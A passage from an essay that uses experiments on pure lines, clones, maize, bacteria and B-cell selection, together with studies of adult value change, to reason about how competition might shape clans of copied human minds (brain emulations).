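The next year he sowed all the beans from 19 of the plants, each of which started a pure line. The lines' average bean weights ranged from about 35 to 64 centigrams, so a farmer who kept only the heaviest line would have grown much heavier beans. Within a line, the weight of the mother bean made no difference to the weight of its offspring. In Johannsen's words, "the *type of the line* determines the average character of the offspring".

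He kept selecting within the heaviest line for six years. The table gives average weights, in centigrams, from his 1909 textbook.

| Harvest | Light mother beans | Heavy mother beans | Offspring of light beans | Offspring of heavy beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | 60 | 70 | 63 | 65 |
| 1903 | 55 | 80 | 75 | 71 |
| 1904 | 50 | 87 | 55 | 57 |
| 1905 | 43 | 73 | 64 | 64 |
| 1906 | 46 | 84 | 74 | 73 |
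| 1907 | 56 | 81 | 69 | 68 |

The heavy mothers outweighed the light ones by 27.5 centigrams on average, but their offspring were slightly lighter than the light mothers' offspring. In the breeder's equation, the selection differential was large and the response was zero, because none of the variation within the line was heritable. A bean was heavy because of its place in the pod or the food its plant had received. The growing season mattered far more than selection. Someone who had kept only heavy beans, with no light ones for comparison, would have seen the average fall from 71 to 57 between 1903 and 1904 and might have blamed selection.

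These results also explained Galton's regression. According to *Sources of Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype Theory* (Roll-Hansen, 2009), Johannsen argued that Galton had worked with mixtures of stable types, and that selection had only sorted them, making some more common at the expense of others. In a mixture, a heavy bean is more likely than a light one to belong to a heavy line, so its weight partly predicts the weight of its offspring. Once the line is known, the bean's own weight adds nothing to the prediction.

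Pearson dismissed Johannsen's statistics as incompetent. Pearson's collaborator George Udny Yule admired the experiment but was still unconvinced in 1906, after several more generations of beans. Later geneticists accepted Johannsen's conclusion that selection does not create the heritable differences it acts on. But Pearson and Weldon were right that in species that mate, selection can keep moving the average in small steps for a very long time, which a pure line of beans could not have shown.

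### Clones of single-celled animals

The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings found much the same in *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal that reproduces by splitting in two. He isolated single cells from a mixed culture and bred a population from each. By 1908 he had eight races with different average lengths, and the differences lasted. Cells within a race varied a lot in length, because a cell that has just divided is short and a well-fed one is large. Breeding from the longest or shortest cells of one race had no lasting effect.

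Jennings got a different result with his next organism, *Difflugia corona*, an amoeba that lives in a shell made of sand grains, with spines on the outside and a ring of teeth around the mouth. The shell does not change once formed, so he could compare parents and offspring without worrying about age or recent meals. In 1916 he reported that selection within a single clone had worked. Starting from one amoeba, he produced stocks that differed in traits such as the number and length of their spines, and the differences persisted in their descendants.

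Heritable differences must therefore have arisen within the clone after it was founded. Some may have come from mutation or from uneven sharing of the cell's hereditary material at division. Jennings identified another route in 1937. When *Difflugia* divides, the new shell forms mouth to mouth with the old one, and the new teeth take shape against the old teeth. When he broke teeth off some shells, their offspring had misshapen mouths, and normal mouths took several generations to return. An injury to a parent could therefore affect its descendants without any change in its genes. This explains the inheritance of teeth better than that of spines, which have no such contact with the parent's shell.

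### Thirty-four clones in a tank

Johannsen and Jennings chose the parents themselves, whereas Scheiner and Yampolsky (1998), in *The evolution of Daphnia pulex in a temporally varying environment*, let clones compete. They stocked each of six tanks with six animals from each of 34 clones of *Daphnia pulex*, a water flea one or two millimetres long that can reproduce without mating. Every six days they drained each tank and put back 500 of its animals, picked at random. Two tanks stayed at 20 °C, while the temperature in the other four varied between 17 and 23 °C, on a regular cycle in two and unpredictably in two. The experiment lasted 72 days, or about ten generations.

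The biologists measured diversity with an index that equals the number of clones when all are equally common and falls towards one as a single clone takes over. In the first five weeks, the index dropped by about half and a third of the clones disappeared. Chance could not explain losses on this scale. The biologists calculated that the random draws of 500 had less than a 0.012% probability of eliminating a clone over the whole experiment.

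The speed of this loss fits the theory of sorting fairly well. If the clones' daily growth rates follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the index falls after $t$ days to

$$D(t) = D(0)\, e^{-(st)^2/2} ,$$

so a drop by half in 35 days requires an $s$ of 0.034. The average growth rate was about 0.19 a day, and the heritabilities that Scheiner and Yampolsky measured imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.03. But the formula predicts that diversity will fall slowly at first and then faster. In most tanks it fell fastest in the first 18 days and then more slowly. A few slow clones probably dropped out early, which left a group of closely matched ones that would take much longer to separate.

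Sorting removed many clones, but the survivors were not clearly better. To measure how fast each clone grew, Scheiner and Yampolsky raised animals alone in vials and timed their first brood. They then estimated each tank's average growth rate from its final mix of clones. Sorting should have favoured growth rate more than any other trait, yet the starting clones averaged 0.192 a day and the final tanks averaged 0.188, with a range of 0.170 to 0.203.

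Part of the explanation is missing data. Contaminated water killed many of the test animals, which left eight clones without a growth rate. Most of these were slow developers, so the true starting average was probably lower than 0.192. An animal's speed alone in a vial may also be a poor guide to how it will do in a tank with thousands of others. A lender who tested templates one at a time and then put their copies to work in large teams could misjudge them for the same reason.

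The tanks also diverged in traits that nobody was trying to select. Adult length started at an average of about 1.65 mm, but in the two tanks with unpredictable temperatures it averaged 1.59 mm in one and 1.70 mm in the other. The first had the lowest diversity of all six tanks and the second had nearly the highest. Even with identical starting pools and similar conditions, the same clones did not reliably win, and only three clones disappeared from every tank.

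### Forty buttercups and 102

*Ranunculus reptans*, a small lakeshore buttercup, spreads by runners that produce new leaf rosettes. In *Effects of four generations of density-dependent selection on life history traits*, van Kleunen and Fischer collected 40 genotypes around Lake Constance and used them to start 32 populations. They planted half of the populations sparsely, with 40 rosettes in a tray, and half densely, with 200. For four generations they replanted each tray with randomly chosen rooted rosettes and excluded seedlings, so a genotype could become more common only by producing more rosettes.

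To compare the lines fairly, they then grew plants from each one at both densities. Plants from the dense lines had 34% fewer branches per rosette than plants from the sparse lines at high density, but 37% more at low density. This reversal was statistically significant, but most other differences were not. Leaves were 6% longer in the dense lines, which could easily be chance, and the balance between flowering and spreading had not changed.

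Crowding itself changed the plants much more than four generations of selection did. Growing at high density cut a plant's branches per rosette by 62% and its number of rosettes by 75%, whichever line it came from.

Chance also affected the sparse lines. If all 40 genotypes were equally common, a random draw of 40 rosettes would include only about 25 of them, while a draw of 200 would include nearly all. The large number of separate lines reduces the risk of mistaking such accidents for selection. The experimenters did not track how common each genotype became, so the results show how sorting affected traits but not how many genotypes survived. Van Kleunen and Fischer also cite an earlier study in which the shares of two clonal types of dandelion changed greatly in four years on plots with different amounts of disturbance.

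A larger experiment on the same species began with clones but continued with seedlings. In *Experimental life-history evolution*, van Kleunen, Fischer and Schmid grew at least three cuttings of each of 102 genotypes and recorded the fraction of rosettes that flowered, which averaged 0.391. They chose the 20 genotypes with the highest fractions and the 20 with the lowest, crossed the plants within each group, and raised the seedlings. The parents averaged 0.537 in the high group and 0.280 in the low group. After two generations of selection, the fraction was 26% higher in the high line than in the low line.

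Their figures can be used to estimate what copying would have achieved. A single cutting had a broad-sense heritability of 0.307, which gives a repeatability of 0.57 for the average of three cuttings. The chosen groups differed by 0.257, so fresh cuttings from them should have differed by about 0.15. The heritability that van Kleunen and colleagues calculated from the actual response, 0.205, implies a difference of only about 0.05 after one generation of crossing. Copying would therefore have been nearly three times as effective in the first round. But with copying, selection in later rounds would have been limited to the same 20 genotypes, whereas each round of crossing produced new ones.

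Several other traits changed along with flowering. The high line grew more compactly, with over a third less spread per rosette, and its flowers had 11% fewer carpels, the parts that hold the seeds. In the original 102 genotypes, the correlation between flowering and spread was −0.38. Leisure scores shift in a similar way when lenders select for output.

van Kleunen and colleagues also tried to select for plasticity, meaning how much a plant's flowering changes when it has to compete with grass. The chosen groups looked very different, at 0.237 and −0.118 on their measure. Yet after two generations their descendants did not differ at all. Almost none of the apparent difference between the parents had been heritable, so this attempt failed for the same reason as Johannsen's selection within a line.

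### How maize went past its starting range

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, analysed 163 ears of maize. They contained 4.7% oil on average, and none had more than about 6%. He planted the ears with the most oil, and his successors have repeated the selection almost every year since. *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations* (Hill, 1982) lists this experiment among those that had not reached a plateau. After about a hundred generations, the high-oil line contained around 20% oil, more than three times as much as any of the original ears.

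Selecting among the original plants could never have raised oil content above 6%. Breeding could, because each new maize plant inherits a new combination of genes from two parents. Suppose 50 genes affect oil content, each with a high-oil and a low-oil version that are equally common. A plant has two copies of each gene, so the average plant has 50 high-oil copies out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 163 plants would have about 63. A plant with all 100 would be ten standard deviations above average, and nobody would ever find one by searching, since the chance of it appearing is one in $2^{100}$. Breeders can still produce such a plant gradually by crossing plants that have different high-oil genes and keeping the best offspring each time.

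The number 50 is realistic. When geneticists crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines and studied the descendants, they found about 50 regions of the genome that affected oil content, most of them slightly. The high-oil maize also still had genetic variation after 48 generations. When breeders began selecting some of it for low oil, its oil content fell.

Recombination is only part of the explanation, because a century is long enough for mutations to contribute too. An experiment that starts with no genetic variation can separate the two effects, which the maize experiment cannot do.

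### Bacteria from a single clone

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve flasks of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. The cells were genetically identical except for a harmless marker that distinguished six of the flasks from the other six. Every day, someone in the laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture to fresh broth, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the sugar runs out. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so every inherited improvement begins as a mutation in one cell.

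Sorting alone would have achieved nothing here, because the bacteria started with no variation to sort. But after 2,000 generations they grew more than a third faster than their ancestor in direct competition. After 50,000 generations they grew about 70% faster and were still improving, though more and more slowly. At around generation 31,000, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the broth all along and that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

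Lenski's group freezes samples every 500 generations, so it can thaw the ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. This makes the comparisons reliable, because a change in the broth or the room affects both. An employer that suspected a clan had changed over the years could run the same test by starting a fresh copy from the original stored template and comparing it with the clan on the same work.

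The bacteria had two advantages that a clan of emulations may lack. Each flask held hundreds of millions of cells by the end of the day, so even very rare mutations kept turning up. A failed mutation also did almost no harm to the population, because the cell carrying it left fewer descendants.

### How much variation does mutation add?

Geneticists measure the supply of new variation by the mutational variance, $V_M$, the variance in a trait that one generation of mutation adds to a genetically uniform population. They usually compare it with the environmental variance, $V_E$, the variance among genetically identical individuals. The estimates Hill collected for the number of bristles on fruit flies ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0022 of $V_E$ per generation. The usual round figure is 0.001. At that rate, mutation raises the heritability of a uniform line by about a tenth of a percentage point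 per generation.

A response builds up slowly from such a small supply. In the first generation it is $i\,V_M/\sigma$, where $i$ is the selection intensity and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the trait. If new variance accumulates at a steady rate, the second generation's response is twice as large and the third's three times, so the total after $T$ generations is roughly

$$\frac{i\,V_M}{\sigma} \times \frac{T(T+1)}{2} .$$

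Hill discusses an experiment by Hollingdale and Barker, who kept half of the flies in each generation of an inbred line. The selection intensity was 0.8 and the standard deviation was 1.8 bristles, so the predicted gain in the first generation was 0.0014 bristles, far too small to detect. Over 20 generations, the predicted gain was 0.30 bristles and the flies gained 0.27. An ordinary population with a heritability of a third would gain about 0.48 bristles in one generation of the same selection.

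Doubling the time roughly quadruples the early response from mutation. Hill concluded that mutation contributes little for about the first 20 generations but can then contribute a lot. In one experiment on flies, mutation alone should eventually have added about 0.4 bristles per generation, and the flies gained about 0.3 per generation between generations 50 and 80. The rate of gain eventually becomes proportional to the number of parents, because more animals produce more mutations.

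These numbers come almost entirely from one trait in one species, and Hill's flies reproduce sexually, so two good mutations that arise in different flies can end up in the same descendant. In a clone, the lineages carrying those mutations compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost. Uniform clones should therefore gain less than the flies from the same supply of mutations, at least when several good ones are spreading at once.

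### What carries over to copied minds

The experiments on fixed sets of clones most closely resemble a closed pool of templates. They suggest that competition would reduce the number of clans quickly at first, then more slowly once the remaining clans were well matched. They also suggest that two economies with the same pool could have different winners, at least if lenders did not keep retesting the stored templates.

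Copied minds cannot repeat what happened in the maize, because templates cannot interbreed. Mutation would add little variation either. A computer can check that a copied file is identical to the original and correct any errors, so the mutational variance of a stored template can be kept at practically zero. Even if uncorrected errors were as frequent as mutations in fruit flies, selection would gain little from them in the first 20 rounds of copying. Most random changes to a working brain would probably also be harmful.

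Johannsen's result is a weaker guide to selection within a clan, because an emulation's copies keep its memories and habits, whereas a bean that grew large in a good spot in the pod does not pass on its size. If lenders start every worker from the original scan, the clan resembles a pure line, and selecting its best performers will achieve nothing. If they copy workers who have spent years on the job, the clan is more like *Difflugia*, whose broken teeth affected its descendants. How much variation copying experienced workers could supply depends on how experience changes people's skills and values.

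A lender could repeat Johannsen's comparison to test whether differences in performance within a clan are luck. After a thousand copies of one lawyer had worked for a year, the lender could take the best and worst performers, make new copies of both from their current brain states, and give all the new copies the same work. If the two groups did equally well, the original differences would have been luck, like the differences in weight among beans from a single line.

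## How does the immune system cope with a limited stock of cells?

The immune system responds to a new infection in two phases. First, the few existing cells that happen to fit the microbe multiply. Then their descendants mutate into new variants, which compete again. A closed pool of templates can only go through the first phase, so immunity gives some idea of what a population can achieve by selecting among its existing members and what it misses without new variation.

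These cells are B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies. An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular foreign molecule, called its antigen, and helps the body destroy whatever carries that molecule. People can make antibodies against viruses that none of their ancestors met, and biologists argued for half a century about how.

### Instruction or selection?

*The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* (De Lerma Barbaro, Balkhi and colleagues, 2025) starts its history of the argument with Paul Ehrlich. Around 1900, Ehrlich proposed that cells carry ready-made "side chains" on their surface, each fitting a certain toxin. In his theory, when a toxin locks onto a side chain, the cell releases that side chain into the blood and makes many more of the same kind.

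This idea lost support when Karl Landsteiner and others showed that animals could make antibodies against almost any synthetic chemical attached to a protein. It seemed absurd that the body would keep matching antibodies in stock for chemicals that had never existed in nature. From the 1920s, most scientists preferred instructive theories, in which the antigen supplies the information. In Linus Pauling's 1940 version, all antibodies start as the same shapeless chain, which folds against the antigen into a complementary shape.

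In instructive theories, a mould has to be present whenever a new antibody forms, which made it hard to explain why antibody levels rise exponentially during an infection. They also did not explain why the body responds faster to a second infection than to the first, or why it does not normally attack its own molecules.

In 1955, the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne returned to the idea of selection. He proposed in *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* that the blood already contains an enormous variety of antibodies, a few of which will fit any new antigen. The antigen would bind these and carry them to cells that could copy them. To do so, the cells would have had to work backwards from a finished protein, but molecular biologists were coming to believe that information could not flow in that direction.

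The Australian virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet avoided the difficulty in 1957 by proposing that selection acts on cells. (David Talmage, an American immunologist, had a similar idea independently.) Burnet's clonal selection theory has five steps:

1. Before any infection, each B cell acquires one kind of antibody at random and displays it on its surface as a receptor.
2. Cells whose receptors fit the body's own molecules die before they mature.
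3. A foreign antigen binds to the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it.
4. Those cells divide again and again. The descendants of each cell form a clone, and all of them make the same antibody.
5. Some members of the clone release antibody into the blood. Others remain as memory cells, so the next infection meets many more cells of the right kind.

*Clonal selection theory*, a page from WEHI, Burnet's old institute in Melbourne, quotes his explanation that contact with the antigen "selects that cell for multiplication". Demand for workers would select templates in the same way. Demand for patent lawyers would multiply the clans of people who were already good at patent law and leave everyone else's template unchanged.

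Burnet thought that the random variety arose only around the time of birth. In *Genes and Antibodies* (Lederberg, 1959), the geneticist Joshua Lederberg pointed out that, if so, the body could never replace a type it lost later, and would need to keep many cells of every type in case of accidents. He proposed instead that new types arise throughout life. As evidence, he cited animals that had learned to tolerate a foreign antigen when young and sometimes regained the ability to react to it as adults, once the antigen had gone. Burnet's stock resembles a closed pool of templates, while Lederberg's resembles a pool that keeps gaining new scans. The bone marrow does keep producing new B cells throughout life.

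### The experiments that settled the argument

According to WEHI's *one cell one antibody*, Burnet showed a draft of his paper to Gus Nossal, a young researcher at the institute. Nossal said he couldn't prove the theory but had a neat way to disprove it, by showing that a single cell could make two different antibodies.

Nossal and Lederberg injected rats with two strains of *Salmonella* bacteria. They separated cells from the rats' lymph nodes, placed each in its own tiny droplet, and added swimming bacteria, first of one strain and then of the other. Antibodies against a strain's flagella, the whip-like tails it swims with, stop it moving. Each cell that stopped bacteria stopped only one strain. Over the next few years, Nossal and his colleagues tested 3,628 such cells and found only two that acted against both strains.

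Other researchers found some rabbit cells that made two antibodies. Lederberg thought this might depend on whether the animals had received the antigens together or one after the other. The single-cell result was also compatible with instructive theories, because each cell might have taken up only one antigen to use as a mould. Nossal and Gordon Ada ruled out this explanation by injecting rats with intensely radioactive antigen. Their method could detect about four molecules in a cell, but they found no antigen in 216 antibody-making cells.

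Biology Pages' *Clonal Selection* describes a 1969 experiment by Ada and Byrt that tested whether cells that fit an antigen exist before exposure to it. They exposed spleen cells to highly radioactive flagella protein from one strain of *Salmonella*, so that any cell that bound the protein would receive a lethal dose of radiation. The surviving cells responded normally to protein from another strain but hardly at all to the first. A non-radioactive version of the first protein did not have this effect. Once the cells that fit an antigen were gone, the other cells could not replace them.

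According to *Toward a molecular understanding of adaptive immunity*, Burnet said his theory would be fully validated if someone took single cells from an animal that had never been exposed to the antigen and showed that each produced a clone with one kind of antibody. Nossal and Beverley Pike did this in 1976, when most immunologists already accepted the theory.

In the same year, Susumu Tonegawa explained where the variety comes from. A B cell builds its antibody genes by cutting out and joining pieces of DNA, and each new cell joins a different combination. De Lerma Barbaro and colleagues mention an earlier proposal in which only 6,000 genes, 3,000 for each half of the antibody, would give nine million antibodies. Even the stock that the first phase sorts therefore comes from constant recombination, which templates cannot undergo.

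### How large does a stock need to be?

The formula for the chance that a pool of templates includes a rare trait also applies to a stock of cells. If a fraction $p$ of all possible cell types fits a new task, a stock of $n$ random types contains at least one that fits with probability $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

For example, a job might need five unrelated abilities, each found in one person in ten. The combination occurs in one person in 100,000, so a random pool of 1,000 people has about a 1% chance of containing it. If an economy had a hundred jobs that each needed a different combination this rare, the pool could properly fill about one of them.

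When $p$ is small, the chance depends almost entirely on $np$. It is 63% when $np$ is 1 and 95% when $np$ is 3, so a laboratory would need to scan about 300,000 random people to be 95% sure of including someone with all five abilities.

Adams, in *Promoting Antibody Diversity*, puts the number of different antibodies the immune system produces at hundreds of billions. Among 100 billion random types, a one-in-a-billion fit would turn up about a hundred times. A random pool of 1,000 people would have a one-in-a-million chance of containing a combination that rare.

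A small stock of cells can recognize more antigens if the fit does not have to be exact. Antibodies cross-react, meaning that they bind molecules similar to their main antigen, though usually less strongly. Talmage argued that a few thousand different antibodies could therefore cover any antigen when several of them act together. Very young animals have few B cells and still respond to a wide range of antigens, which immunologists once called the tadpole paradox. If jobs don't require an exact fit either, the relevant $p$ is the share of people who could do the work well enough, which may be much larger than the share who would be ideal. A team could also divide the job in the example, since a random pool of 1,000 would contain about a hundred people with each of the five abilities, even if nobody had all of them.

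Rarity also affects values. If one person in 1,000 can do a job, 58% of the random pools of 1,000 that include such a person include only one. In those pools, nobody competes with that person for the work, so everyone in that trade has whatever values that person has. Selection then has no consistent effect on values, although those values could be far from the human average.

### How B cells improve on the original stock

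The B cell that responds to a new antigen may bind it only weakly. Its descendants can come to bind it more strongly in germinal centres, which are temporary clusters of dividing B cells in the lymph nodes and spleen. Immunologists call this process affinity maturation, where affinity means how strongly an antibody binds its antigen.

*Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation* (Sprumont and Bannard, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about a day. In one part of the germinal centre, the cells divide and an enzyme mutates their antibody genes. They then move to another part, where they collect antigen and display fragments of it to helper T cells. Cells with stronger receptors collect more antigen, get more help, and divide more times in the next cycle.

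The enzyme makes about one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per division. The variable parts of the two antibody genes are about 700 letters long, so a daughter cell gets 0.7 new mutations on average. Only 1–2% of mutations strengthen binding, while about 15% weaken it and about 30% damage the receptor. Even so, the B cells' binding often becomes tens or hundreds of times stronger within one or two weeks.

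DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*. They gave mice B cells that all had the same receptor, so there was nothing to sort at the start, as with the bacteria grown from a single clone. They then immunised the mice and sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres. The median cell bound the antigen more strongly than its ancestor in 117 of the 119 centres, and by day 20 it bound about ten times as strongly. In simulations with the same mutations but no selection for binding, binding strength fell to about a fifth of its original level.

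To see what the cells could have achieved, DeWitt and colleagues also tested almost every possible change of a single amino acid (one of the protein's building blocks) in the original receptor. Of 4,145 changes, 149 at least doubled the binding strength, while 1,474 at least halved the binding strength or the amount of receptor on the cell surface. The germinal centres missed most of the useful changes. Of the 104 best, 64 needed two or more mutations close together, and the strongest cells from the main experiment had only one of those 64. Even after ten weeks, the best cells had improved mainly by combining the easy changes. New variation can therefore improve a population well beyond its original stock while most of the possible improvements remain out of reach.

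Mutation also puts good receptors at risk. One successful cell's descendants can take over a germinal centre of 2,000 cells in a few days, after about ten divisions. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, calculated that at the normal mutation rate only 18 of 1,024 descendants would keep the founder's version of one of the two antibody genes. In 12 centres where this kind of takeover had happened, about a third of the cells they sequenced still had it. The team found that cells almost stop mutating while they multiply quickly, then start again before the next round of selection. In Rockefeller University's *New understanding of B cell mutation strategies could have implications for vaccines*, Julia Merkenschlager, who led a related study, compares this to banking good mutations. A lender can do the same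 by saving a trained copy before its duplicates try anything new.

### How many clones survive?

Sprumont and Bannard estimate that 50 to 200 B cell clones start each germinal centre. In *Visualizing antibody affinity maturation in germinal centers*, Tas, Mesin and colleagues (2016) marked B cells with different colours and sequenced individual germinal centres. They found that a single clone soon took over some centres, while others still had many clones at the peak of the response. A computer model in *Understanding repertoire sequencing data through a multiscale computational model* started with about 200 clones and had an average of 12 left after 21 days.

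In the experiment by DeWitt and colleagues, the cells that started the largest takeovers ranked, on average, only around the 65th percentile of their germinal centre for binding strength. Selection still worked because the bias towards stronger cells was consistent across thousands of separate decisions. A lender who could test a thousand copies of each template would back a weaker template over a stronger one far less often.

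Weak clones can also survive alongside much stronger ones. Sprumont and Bannard describe germinal centres in which the strongest cells bound the antigen over 1,000 times more tightly than the weakest. In mice with influenza, they found that the cells that left to produce antibody varied about as much as those that stayed. DeWitt and colleagues suggest a simpler reason why many cells are weak: they have just had a bad mutation and will soon die. But almost all the B cells in the germinal centres they studied started with the same receptor, so this explanation cannot account for weaker clones persisting in competition with stronger ones.

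Sprumont and Bannard suggest that weaker cells get some help from T cells, but less than stronger cells do, so they fall behind gradually. They acknowledge that this part of their account rests largely on a single study. Variety also helps the body because antibodies can attach to different parts of a virus, and the one that binds most tightly is useless if it attaches to a part the virus doesn't need. Specialised trades would preserve several clans for a similar reason. Weaker clans would not have this protection in a trade where every lender wanted the same contracts at the lowest price.

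Clones that start out weak sometimes become the most valuable. Some of the best antibodies against HIV come from B cells whose original receptors showed no measurable binding to the virus in laboratory tests. Sprumont and Bannard call such gaps "holes" in the starting stock, which mutation and selection can fill over time. Among templates, the equivalent of a weak clone would be someone with little talent for a job whose copies became excellent at it. Sorting alone could never produce that improvement.

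### When the best-suited type is missing

A gap in the stock matters more if the environment keeps changing. In *Failure of the fittest*, Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) modelled populations in such an environment. Each individual has a trait, such as the temperature it prefers, and its death rate rises with the square of the trait's distance from an ideal value, which moves at a constant speed $c$. Individuals reproduce by copying themselves, with small random changes to the trait of standard deviation $\sigma$, and crowding limits the population to about $K$ individuals.

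Earlier theory assumed an infinite population, in which somebody always has the ideal trait. It predicts that the population settles at a fraction

$$1 - \frac{c^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

of its maximum, so faster change shrinks it smoothly. Simulated populations of limited size followed this prediction at low speeds. Above a certain speed, they collapsed.

The cause is the loss of the best-suited type. In a population that reproduces by copying, everyone alive in the distant future will descend from the few individuals closest to the ideal. If the ideal moves too fast, a finite population no longer contains anyone who has reached it. The whole population then descends from the best individual available, at some distance $z$ behind the ideal, and its size falls by roughly a further $z^2/2$. To avoid this, the population needs a size of about

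$$\ln K \approx \frac{c^2}{2\sigma^3} .$$

Doubling the speed of change quadruples the logarithm of the required population size. If 10,000 individuals were just enough at one speed, twice the speed would require about $10^{16}$. With $K = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, the population loses its ideal type at about 30% of the maximum speed that infinite-population theory predicts it could survive. Simulated sexual populations showed no such collapse, because recombination lets the large middle of the population produce the next generation's best individuals.

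A closed pool of templates would fall behind sooner than these populations because it lacks their steady supply of small mutations. Suppose the ideal level of some trait for a job starts at the human average and rises by 0.1 standard deviations per round. The highest scorer in a random pool of 1,000 is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations above average, so the ideal would pass everyone in the pool after about 32 rounds. With a pool of 10,000, this would take about 38 rounds. The clans' work would fall steadily further short of what the job needed, and employers might turn to other people or to machines, though the clans would not die out as the populations in the model did.

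The change has this effect only if it continues in one direction. If the ideal moved back and forth within the range of the pool, lenders could reopen stored templates as they became useful again, much as memory cells respond to a returning infection.

Larger mutations also prevented the collapse in the simulations by Hall and colleagues. When offspring can differ a lot from their parents, a descendant of an ordinary individual can by chance surpass the current best.

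### Searching for the missing person

B cells acquire their receptors before anyone knows which microbes will arrive, but people who scan brains can choose whom to scan after looking at the job. If the job needs a combination of traits found in one person in 100,000, about 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people would have it. Even if only one in a thousand of them agreed to a destructive scan, there would be 80 candidates. A laboratory that could recognise such a person would need one more scan instead of another 300,000. But recruiting people for the skills of a particular trade would also select for that trade's values.

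Templates can also learn, whereas a B cell's receptor changes only when its genes do. The job discussed earlier needs five unrelated abilities, each found in one person in ten. A random pool of 1,000 people has a 1% chance of including someone with all five and a 37% chance of including someone with at least four, but on average it includes about nine people with at least three. If training could supply any two of the abilities, lenders would have about nine candidates for a job that the pool almost certainly could not fill without training.

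## Can the copies' own experience supply new variation?

A copy keeps the memories and habits of the mind it was made from, so it can inherit differences that mind acquired at work, and competition can select among those differences. Whether this moves a clan's values steadily in one direction depends on which version of the mind the owner copies, how far the copies diverge, and whether the changes last.

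### The stored file or the best worker

Suppose a lender wants 1,000 new copies of Anna. If the lender loads her original scan again, every round starts with the same person, and the changes in last year's copies don't carry over. If the lender instead duplicates the copy that did best last year, as she is now, the next 1,000 start with that copy's changes and then diverge further. The pool's variation can then change without anyone adding a template.

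People work much better when they are rested and interested than when they are tired or bored. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that an owner could therefore save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when she was at her peak, and start a copy from that moment for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies.

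The same routine would prevent values from drifting. An owner could check a saved state's loyalties with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, then replace each copy before experience had changed it much. The copies would have to accept deletion. Shulman used "superorganisms" to mean groups of related emulations that would accept it to serve shared aims, and he expected competition to favour them.

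Shulman's second proposal was to change minds deliberately. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, build the next template from the best performers and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the emulation software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expected most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. The process would alternate between making new variants and selecting among them, as affinity maturation does in B cells.

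Hanson had considered something similar in 1994, including torturing copies that all started from the same state or making drug-like changes to them. He did not advocate such experiments and suspected that ordinary human values were flexible enough to make them unnecessary.

An owner could combine Shulman's two proposals by training many copies, choosing the best, and then running only short-lived copies of her until a better one appeared. The clan's values would stay constant while the owner used the same saved copy, and would change abruptly when the owner replaced it.

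In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that a clan could stay competitive by running only short-lived copies of one central version, because he thought this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies who spend years in different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the specialist in it. Hanson also thought that values might be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so if an owner let copies' skills adapt to local conditions, their values might change too and be expensive to correct.

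He did expect all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation and to share her values. He disagreed with Shulman mainly about how large such groups would become. Short-lived copies suit tasks that need little new knowledge. But a patent lawyer's stored file goes out of date when the law changes, and her owner then has to retrain it or copy someone who has kept up. Values therefore have more chances to change in work that changes often.

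### How much do adults change?

Questionnaires exaggerate how much people change, because random error makes two sets of answers differ even when the person has stayed the same. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch adults for 12 years and measured nine values seven times. Scores from surveys a year apart had an average correlation of only 0.53. The correlation over the full 12 years was 0.44.

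People's values probably did not change much in the first year, so most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 must be error or passing moods. (The questionnaire measured two of the values with a single item each.) If perfectly stable values would also have produced a correlation of about 0.53, the correlation over 12 years without error would be $0.44/0.53 = 0.83$. People who started with identical values would then differ after 12 years with a standard deviation of

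$$\sqrt{1 - 0.83^2} \approx 0.56 .$$

Leijen and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each person's scores, which separates steady change from the scatter around it. Their figures imply a spread of between 0.50 and 0.74 standard deviations after 12 years, depending on which value is measured. At a steady rate, the spread would reach 0.1 standard deviations in about two years. If values change at random instead, the spread grows with the square root of time and would reach 0.1 in four or five months.

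Selection depends on these differences between people, which can exist even when the average stays the same. In the Dutch study, the average importance of hedonism did not change in any generation, but some individuals came to value it more and others less.

Changes that everybody shares move the average without giving an employer anything to choose between. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-term surveys with 166,971 participants. Average extraversion was 0.78 standard deviations lower at age 90 than at 15, and average conscientiousness was 0.48 higher. If emulations aged in the same way, a clan that always copied its experienced workers would gradually take on the traits of older people.

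Training for a job might change everyone faster. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years and conscientiousness fell by 0.25. Some of these changes may have been ordinary growing up. But if training caused even half the rise in agreeableness, training a template for a new profession could shift some of its traits as much as a good deal of competition would.

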